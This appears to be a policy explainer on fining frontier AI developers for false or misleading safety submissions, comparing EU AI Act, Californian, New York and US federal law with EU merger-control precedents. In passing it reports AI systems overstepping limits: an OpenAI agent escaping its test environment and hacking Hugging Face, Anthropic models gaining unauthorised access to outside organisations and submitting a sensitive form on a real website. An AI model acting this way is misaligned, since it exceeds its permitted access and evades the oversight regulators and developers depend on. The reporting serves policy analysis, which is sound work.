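# Fines for misleading safety information from frontier AI developers

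## Why do regulators rely on what AI developers tell them?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments have begun to regulate them because such models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could act against the intentions of the people who run them. The European Union regulates them through its AI Act, and California and New York through state laws. In all three places, the regulator works mainly from documents the developer wrote about tests it chose, ran and interpreted itself.

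A submission is any document or answer that a company gives a regulator, whether required, requested or volunteered. Some submissions will be wrong by accident, and others may be slanted in favor of the company, which has money at stake in the outcome. One possible remedy is to fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading submissions, separately from any fine for releasing an unsafe model. The European Commission has long had the power to fine companies that mislead it about mergers, and its use of that power is the closest thing to a test of this idea.

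### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

Regulators cannot ask about a model they have never heard of, so they rely on developers to tell them about unreleased ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it did not intend to release. Its staff already used the model heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and had not gone through full pre-release testing, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release.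 The staff may be mistaken, but few people outside the companies could check.

Developers also hold raw test results that they publish only in summary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

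In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to learn about a company's use of its own models: which tasks the models perform, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These details bear on safety because a model that works on AI research could corrupt safety studies or its successors' training data if its goals had gone wrong or an intruder had tampered with it.

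Regulators also know less than developers about incidents, and even a forthcoming company withholds some information about them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had, among other things, run commands on a server through a software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, though it briefed the White House and notified the government agencies concerned. In its August risk report, it redacted another incident completely. The Next Web reported that an instance of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare the draft with internal records, rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

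Outsiders sometimes get access to developers' internal models and information, but only on terms the company accepts. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about their use. A later METR review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

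Regulators have powers that METR lacks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it may evaluate a model when the developer's information proves insufficient or when its scientific panel raises an alert. The office must therefore often rely on the developer's own documents to decide whether an evaluation is needed. Christoph adds that the unit in charge of the riskiest models is small and that few independent experts can evaluate them.

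### The documents

Five kinds of document carry most of the information.

- A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for, what level of ability counts as a threshold, and what protections follow when a model crosses it. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary; three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026.
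- A system card describes one model at its release, with test results and the company's conclusions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the AI Office receives a counterpart, the model report.
- A risk assessment looks at all of a company's models together with its safeguards and arrives at an overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes one, under the name Risk Report, every three to six months.
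- An incident report tells the regulator or the public about something that went wrong, such as a theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or a model that escaped its controls.
- An answer to a request for information responds to a regulator's formal written demand for facts or documents. Here the regulator chooses the questions. In the other four the developer largely decides what to discuss and at what length.

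### One claim, from test to file

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model "does not give substantial help with biological weapons". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, shows in unusual detail how a company arrives at such a statement. Errors or omissions could occur at each of seven points in the process.

1. Somebody has to define "substantial". Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. The second definition used to cover models that could "significantly help" such a team, The Next Web reported, so the same model might have crossed the old line and not the new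 one. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 and also wrote that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A filing that contained only the first statement would be true in every word, and it would still be misleading information: it would leave a false impression by omission.

2. The developer chooses the tests. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran five automated biology tests, three on known weapons and two on novel ones. It held no sessions in which experts try to draw harmful help from the model, and no trials that compare people working with and without it. The company's reason was that Sonnet 5 was less capable than models it had already assessed. Anthropic stated all this openly. Another developer could list the tests it ran and let the reader assume the rest.

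3. The developer decides which version to test and how hard to push it. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies saved at different stages of training, as well as a version without safeguards, and it reported the highest score on each test. A company that reported one early snapshot could understate what the finished model can do. So could a company that put little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training. On paper, a weakly tested model and a weak model look the same.

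4. Someone turns scores into a verdict. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but asked what number would have changed it. Without an answer fixed beforehand, a regulator cannot easily tell a sound judgement from a convenient one.

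5. The claim may rest on safeguards rather than on inability. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5 as if it had reached CB-1, so for known weapons its finding of low risk depends on filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where some 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, gave feedback on Anthropic's models. These people generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that disabled the filters disabled the logging too, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked these platforms. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse, and in August the company revised its February verdict from very low risk to low. Nothing in the account suggests an intent to deceive. The February report was wrong all the same, and a regulator who read it would have had no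 way to know.

6. Managers approve the text. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive with the title of Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Doubts can disappear on the way. The summary of the Sonnet 5 card calls the model's help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons "limited", and adds in brackets that the company is uncertain how far the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. Cut the brackets, and the claim becomes a good deal stronger than the evidence.

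7. The claim reaches the regulator and begins to age. The company may condense or redact the material for the file. It may also change its tests or its model afterwards. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model, one of which records that the company had updated some of its alignment tests after release. A regulator with an older copy, and no such list, would be reading about tests that the developer had since replaced.

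### Two kinds of penalty

A regulator that discovers a fault in this chain may have two grounds for a fine. A procedural penalty is for breaking a duty that a company owes the regulator during the regulator's work, such as the duty to answer truthfully. If the AI Office requests every biology test result for a model and the developer leaves out the run with the highest score, the developer has committed a procedural offence even if its safeguards are excellent. A substantive penalty is for breaking the rule that the regulator exists to enforce. If the developer hands over the alarming result but then releases the model without adequate protection, it has answered honestly and failed to mitigate a serious risk.

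Proving that a company's answer was incomplete is a much narrower task for a regulator than proving that its model was too dangerous to release. The regulator needs to compare the answer with what the company had in its files, although it must still learn that the missing file exists. Proving that the model was too dangerous would require the regulator to win an argument about science that experts have not settled.

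Whether developers need this extra threat is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published frameworks and reports give regulators a written record to use if a claim proves false. The argument has some force, but it holds only if somebody finds the falsehood and the discovery hurts the company, and neither is certain. The same paper also notes that pressure to disclose can discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely. A developer could avoid having bad results to hide by not running the tests that might produce them.

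### The comparison with merger control

Merger control has faced a similar problem for longer. Companies that want to merge must notify the European Commission and wait for its approval if their sales exceed certain thresholds. They file a standard form, the Form CO, in which they describe their products, markets, market shares and competitors, and they attach internal documents. The Commission then has 25 working days for a first review, which it can extend to 35. If it has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth investigation that normally lasts another 90 working days. In that time, a team of officials must understand an industry that the companies have worked in for decades.

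The European Commission can approve a merger, prohibit it or approve it on conditions. The usual condition is divestiture, in which the companies sell part of their business to a buyer who can preserve competition. To decide what they must sell, officials need to know what the companies own, what they are developing and which assets belong together, and the companies hold much of that information. A false answer can therefore lead to approval of a harmful merger or to the sale of the wrong assets. The Commission has fined Facebook, General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich for giving incorrect or misleading information in merger reviews.

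The parallel with AI is close in the ways that matter for a procedural fine. Officials have little time, the company that holds the facts wants a particular outcome, and the evidence that a statement was false is usually in that company's own records. The same institution is also involved in both cases, because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

Other features of merger control may not carry over. In a merger case, the Commission routinely questions rivals and customers, who know the market and stand to lose from a bad decision. A rival AI developer can try out a competitor's public model, but neither it nor customers can see which tests the competitor left out of a report. Market shares are also easier to check than dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, notes the lack of a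 rigorous science of AI evaluation and recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Finally, a merger is a single event, and the Form CO describes a market at about the time of the decision, whereas developers retrain their models, add tools and change safeguards from month to month. A statement that was accurate in June can be false by September even if nobody lied, so a fine for misleading submissions would need a rule on when a developer must correct earlier filings.

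## Which laws already penalise misleading statements by AI developers?

The European Union and California can already fine a frontier developer for a misleading statement about safety, and a New York law with a similar ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no such law for AI, but a general federal statute makes it a crime to lie to the government. The laws differ in which statements they cover, what the developer must have known, and how large the fine can be. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million in the European Union and $1 million per violation in California.

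| Law | Duty | State of mind | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) | General-purpose AI providers must not supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Companies must not give such information to national authorities or certifying bodies in reply to a request | Affects the fine, but is not a condition for it | 1% of worldwide yearly turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower) | National authorities |
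| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, if large, about following their own safety framework | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General |
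| United States, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Nobody may make materially false statements to the federal government | Knowing and wilful | For a company, usually $500,000 or twice the gain or loss; for individuals, also up to five years in prison | Federal prosecutors |

### The European fines

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a general-purpose AI provider for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

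Under Article 101(1)(b), the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently failed to comply with an Article 91 request or "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", in the words of the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*. Because negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. For example, a developer could owe a fine if its staff copied the biology scores of an early snapshot into an answer about the finished model and nobody checked, even if everyone involved believed the figures. The error does not have to be important, although the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

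The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's substantive rules for general-purpose models, so in principle a developer can be fined as much for hiding a dangerous test result as for failing to act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

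Elsewhere in the Act, Article 99(5) sets a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, on fines for false answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI products. The same article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER XII*, allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for most other breaches and 7% for prohibited practices. A company whose honest answer would reveal a prohibited practice therefore faces a lower cap for lying than for the practice, although it could owe both fines if the truth came out.

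Article 99(5) matters to frontier developers only for part of their business, such as selling a tool for screening job applicants. The main rules for such high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Reports that nobody requested

Article 99(5) covers only information given "in reply to a request". Article 101(1)(b) lacks those words, but it is unclear whether it therefore covers unrequested information too. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports without being asked. If Article 101(1)(b) covers only answers to requests, a developer could send a misleading model report without breaching it.

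The wording supports the wider reading. The phrase about misleading information follows a comma and an "or" and does not mention a request, whereas the same legislators stated that limit explicitly in Article 99(5). A narrow reading would also exempt the documents in which developers have the most freedom to choose what they discuss.

There are also good arguments that the fine covers only replies to the Commission's requests. The phrase appears in the same list item as failure to comply with an Article 91 request, and the Commission must warn of the fine in each such request, which makes most sense if the fine is for bad answers. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 101 mentions only providers that "do not properly provide requested information or documents". The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly ties its equivalent fine to replies. The contrast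 with Article 99(5) is also weaker than it looks, because that wording dates from the Commission's first proposal in 2021, and negotiators added the fines for general-purpose models much later. Finally, EU courts expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis.

No court has ruled on the question. The wider reading fits the wording somewhat better, but a company fined over an unrequested report would have a serious argument on appeal.

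The AI Office could easily avoid the problem by sending an Article 91 request for the same model report, together with a confirmation that the report is correct and complete. A false confirmation would then be a false answer to the request. The Commission could also use Article 101(1)(a), which allows fines for breaking the Act's rules. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, have a legal duty to assess risks and report serious incidents, and an incident report that left out the main facts would arguably breach it. The code of practice is voluntary, so breaking a commitment made under it is not itself an offence. The Commission only takes such commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

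The fine is harder to apply to informal conversations. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for assessing compliance, and that it turns to formal powers when those dialogues do not resolve its concerns. On the narrow reading, a developer that misled officials in such a dialogue would not risk a fine under Article 101(1)(b) until it received a formal request.

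### Once the Commission opens a case

The Commission set out the procedure for fines in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence, and under Article 7(3) the information in it must be correct, complete and not misleading.

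The regulation sets no separate fine for breaking the duty in Article 7(3), so the Commission would have to rely on Article 101(1)(b) of the Act. It is unclear whether that clause covers replies to preliminary findings, because a company chooses whether to reply and does so outside Article 91. Article 7(3) cannot resolve this, because an implementing regulation cannot add offences to the Act it implements.

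Under Article 6(2), the Commission may reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, it might drop a case about poor security because the developer states that only a handful of employees can copy the model's weights. If a theft later showed that hundreds could, the Commission could resume the case and also seek a fine for the false statement. Reopening may worry a developer more than that fine, because the developer could again be fined for the underlying breach or ordered to withdraw the model.

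The time limits help a developer whose falsehood stays hidden, because the Commission's five years to impose a fine run from the day of the conduct, not its discovery. Some steps in investigating that conduct, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the five years. The absolute limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

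If a developer submits a misleading model report in March 2027 and nobody investigates, the power to fine it expires in March 2032, so an engineer who comes forward that April is too late. If the Commission sends a request about the report in March 2030, it has until March 2035 to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, however, the period begins only when the conduct ends. The regulation does not make clear whether a company that knows its old report is wrong and leaves it uncorrected is still committing the offence, which could determine whether developers have a reason to correct their reports.

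### The first requests for information

The AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and gives the documents' title as "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in an interview reported on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September, but that is probably the date of the publicity rather than of the letters, because Virkkunen made a written statement that day, which Boursorama's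 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) covered.

The number of companies needs similar care. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* put it at more than 30, which could suggest that the Commission had questioned 30 companies about dangerous models. Euractiv separates two sets of requests:

- The safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. She explained that not every provider received one, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The questions concerned protection against theft of a model by people or by AI, the access that developers give to outside evaluators, their response to outside safety recommendations, and their monitoring of how people use a released model.
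- The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

By early October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had slipped out of control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying an article by the broadcaster Euronews, adds that the AI Office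 sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On the narrow reading of Article 101(1)(b), the fine would cover the companies' answers to these requests but not their earlier disclosures.

In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Some wrong answers could be proved, for example by comparing a company's count of incidents with its internal logs, but a company has far more room to give a flattering account of how it has changed its practices.

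It is disputed whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it does not, a developer could argue that a fine for a misleading answer was based on a request the Commission had no right to make.

The requests have not led to a fine so far. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must issue preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine is very unlikely before 2027. According to Euractiv, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request only after sending it a further request.

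### California's ban

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its ban on misleading statements is wider than the European one in that it covers statements to any audience, including those in blog posts and published system cards as well as filings with the state.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's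 control. A false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside the ban. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller company that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would break the law without owing a civil penalty under it.

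California's ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms where its filters were not running. If the staff believed what they wrote, the report was made in good faith, but whether it was reasonable depends on how thoroughly a careful company would have searched for gaps in its own safeguards. This is in effect much the same test as the EU's for negligence, except that California also requires the falsehood to be material.

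Legislators added this exemption during the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and they let companies send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. These last two changes reduced the number of people able to notice a misleading statement.

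For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer that repeated a false claim in several documents might owe several penalties, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. It does create records that investigators can use, because a company that redacts a published safety document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

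Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and no lawsuit over a misleading statement has been widely reported. The best-known accusation is more about a company's conduct than its statements. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Vague frameworks therefore protect companies, because it is hard to prove that a company misstated its compliance with a rule that has two plausible meanings.

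### New York and Congress

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents, but this would not have covered careless errors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Attorney General can sue over false statements as well as missing reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

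US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills connects these penalties with failure to comply with the board's standards and mentions no separate offence of misleading the board. If the penalties did extend to false submissions, a company could be fined up to $25 million for a falsehood that stood for 100 days, and it could stop the daily penalties at any time by correcting the falsehood. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

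The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft that circulated in June, would instead override state laws on AI development for three years, while still letting states regulate how people deploy and use AI. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. A state ban on misleading statements might be overridden if courts treated it as a rule about development rather than about public honesty, and developers would have good reason to challenge it in court.

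### General laws against false statements

The federal false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It applies to volunteered statements as well as requested ones, whereas it is unclear whether Article 101(1)(b) does. A developer that knowingly gave false test results to a federal agency could be prosecuted, and so could the employee who wrote them down. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false and knew the conduct was unlawful, so a careless error is not a crime under this statute. The statute normally doesn't cover reports sent only to California or New York.

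Half-truths are also hard to prosecute under Section 1001. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a related statute, on false statements to influence lenders and bank regulators, does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Section 1001 separately forbids concealing a material fact by "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose that fact. For example, a filing might truthfully place a model below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold but leave out the help the model could still give well-resourced attackers. California's ban on misleading statements would probably cover that filing, but a federal prosecutor would have a much weaker case.

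Other laws protect particular audiences, such as consumers and investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but for a first deception it usually obtains only an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company disobeys. Securities law forbids intentional or reckless falsehoods and misleading half-truths in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. Damages depend on what investors lost, so for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars they could far exceed any penalty under SB 53. But securities law protects people who trade on what a company tells them, so a lie in a confidential report to a safety regulator would not normally give investors a claim unless the company had misled them too.

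## What does EU merger law punish, and what must be proved?

Under EU merger law, the European Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, even if the merger was harmless and the information did not affect its decision. The Commission must prove that the information was false or gave a false impression, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

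Article 14(1) of the EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) covers what companies write in a merger notification and related filings, how they answer requests for information, and what they show or tell officials during an inspection.

The cap on fines for misleading information is 1% of the whole corporate group's yearly turnover. For a group with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €200 million, a third of what the AI Act would allow. Article 14(2) sets a cap of 10% for merging without approval or breaking a condition of approval. A company that hides a factory it would have had to sell therefore faces a lower cap than one that promises to sell the factory and then keeps it.

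The Commission can fine the company being bought as well as the buyer, and it can also fine a rival or customer that misleads it when answering a request. The article applies to individuals only if they control a company, whereas the US false-statement statute also covers ordinary employees.

### Simple requests and requests by decision

The Commission can ask for information in two ways. In both, it must give the same details as in a request under the AI Act, including the possible penalties. The two ways differ in what happens to a company that does not answer.

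| Company's response | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, or a late one | No fine | Fine of up to 1% of turnover, and daily penalties |
| Incomplete answer | No fine, unless the gap makes the answer misleading | Fine of up to 1% of turnover, and daily penalties |
| Incorrect or misleading answer | Fine of up to 1% of turnover | Fine of up to 1% of turnover, and daily penalties |

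The daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each working day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for the group with €20 billion in annual turnover. They are meant to make the company give a complete and correct answer, so they stop once it does.

A company that receives a simple request is thus safer not answering than telling a half-truth. But merging companies rarely stay silent, because they want approval quickly. If their conduct forces the Commission to request the information by decision, its review deadline is suspended, which delays the merger.

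AI developers are under less pressure than merging companies to answer "simple" requests. They do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model, so answering it slowly does not delay the release.

### The duty to disclose

The detailed rules that applied in the recent cases required companies to make a "full and honest disclosure" of the facts relevant to the merger. The Form CO ended with a declaration, which someone had to sign on the companies' behalf, that the information was true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, that estimates were their best estimates, and that opinions were sincere. A company would break this promise by submitting a sales forecast it did not believe, but not simply because a forecast turned out wrong.

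Companies may not pick the facts they consider relevant and leave out the rest. The European Commission established this in a 1999 case against Deutsche Post and repeated it in *Case M.8181* (2021), when it fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich for concealing a research project. The correct information must also appear where the form or question requires it. A company cannot excuse a false answer by pointing to an annex or to something it mentioned in a meeting.

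In practice, the European Commission has not always fined companies for misleading statements made informally. In *Case M.8436* (2019), it fined General Electric for failing to disclose in its formal notification a wind turbine it was developing. The company had made statements similar to those in the notification in draft forms and other exchanges with officials, but the Commission used these only as background. A regulator that wants to be able to punish a false statement would therefore do well to get it repeated in a formal document.

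### Intent, negligence and legal advice

To show intent or negligence, the Commission relies on a test that the EU's General Court applied to Marine Harvest, a salmon producer that had completed a takeover without approval. The test is met if the company "cannot be unaware" of the nature of its conduct, whether or not it knows that it is breaking the law. For a false submission, the Commission can therefore argue from what a careful company in the same position would have known, without direct evidence that anyone planned to lie.

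The European Commission found General Electric negligent for several reasons. The questions on the form were clear, and the company had notified many mergers before. It had described its competitors' future turbines at length, so it evidently understood what the form was asking. Officials had also told it that its development plans mattered to their review, and its representative had signed the declaration, which mentioned possible fines.

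General Electric argued that its reliance on lawyers should reduce the fine. The Commission disagreed, citing the General Court's view that a company cannot escape a fine because its lawyer misjudged the law. Clients are also fully responsible for answers that lawyers send on their behalf, as under the AI Act. Without this rule, a company could protect itself by hiring a lawyer willing to approve a narrow reading of every question.

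### Effect on the outcome

General Electric also pointed out that the Commission approved its merger unconditionally after receiving the correct information, but this was not a defence. The duty to supply correct information applies whatever the Commission would have decided, and a false statement can break the law even if officials discover it before they decide.

Requiring proof that misleading information changed the decision would be hard to apply, because officials would have to reconstruct the decision they would have made with the missing facts. Companies would also escape punishment whenever officials caught the lie before it did any damage.

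The importance of an error still matters to some extent. In a case about the mineral producer Omya, the General Court held that the European Commission may demand the correction of errors that could significantly affect its assessment. The court judged this by what the Commission could reasonably have believed at the time, rather than with hindsight. The Commission drew on that judgment in the Sigma-Aldrich case when it described the information it is entitled to receive. A fine for a misprinted postcode is therefore unlikely, although Article 14(1) does not explicitly exempt minor errors.

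### When the offence is complete

The Commission treats a false submission as an instantaneous offence, complete when it is filed, so a later correction cannot undo it. General Electric withdrew its notification and filed a correct one within two weeks, but the Commission did not count this in the company's favour.

The Commission has three years from the filing to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period. It must still impose the fine within six years, not counting time spent in court. Sigma-Aldrich gave the first of its false answers on 2 June 2015, and the Commission fined it on 3 May 2021, about a month before the six years ran out. The AI Act's equivalent periods are five and ten years, which give a slow investigation more time.

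If the Commission treats false AI submissions as instantaneous offences too, a developer that knowingly leaves an old report uncorrected would not be committing a continuing offence. The limitation period would start on the day of filing, and a developer that discovered an error would have less reason to report it.

### Answers that are literally true

In the Sigma-Aldrich decision, the European Commission distinguished misleading information from incorrect information, which does not reflect reality. Misleading information may be accurate taken alone, but is so incomplete that it would reasonably lead officials to believe something untrue.

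An omission alone is therefore not enough for a fine. A company that leaves a required section of the Form CO blank usually faces a delay, because the Commission's deadline starts only when the notification is complete, but it risks a fine if it fills the section with a half-truth. The AI Act goes further by listing incomplete information alongside incorrect and misleading information, so the Commission need not show that an omission created a false impression.

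Sigma-Aldrich concerned an answer that was arguably literally true. The Commission had asked the company whether it had "any" research agreements with other companies related to certain laboratory chemicals. It replied that it had no "formal" agreements for its "current" products, but it had an agreement to develop a new product for use with those chemicals. The company argued that its answer was correct because the new product was not yet on the market.

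The Commission considered the answer false and said it would have been misleading even if true. The question was about any agreement, and Sigma-Aldrich did not say in its reply that it had answered a narrower question. A company may interpret a question narrowly, but it has to tell the Commission so.

The law is this strict because officials have only weeks to examine a market. The General Court has accepted that they cannot check everything they receive, and that the procedure is based, "of necessity and to a certain extent, on trust". Officials would need far more time if they had to check every adjective for a hidden limit on the claim.

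American perjury law puts more of the burden on the questioner. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified in 1966 about the assets of his bankrupt company. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and he replied that "the company" had once had an account in Zurich. That was true, but he had also held a personal Swiss account for about five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

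The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the perjury statute covers only statements that a witness believes to be untrue, so it does not cover true statements that imply something false. In his view, the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question, and should have asked it again. Burger also worried that honest witnesses, who often give muddled answers under pressure, would face prosecution if juries could convict them for what their words implied.

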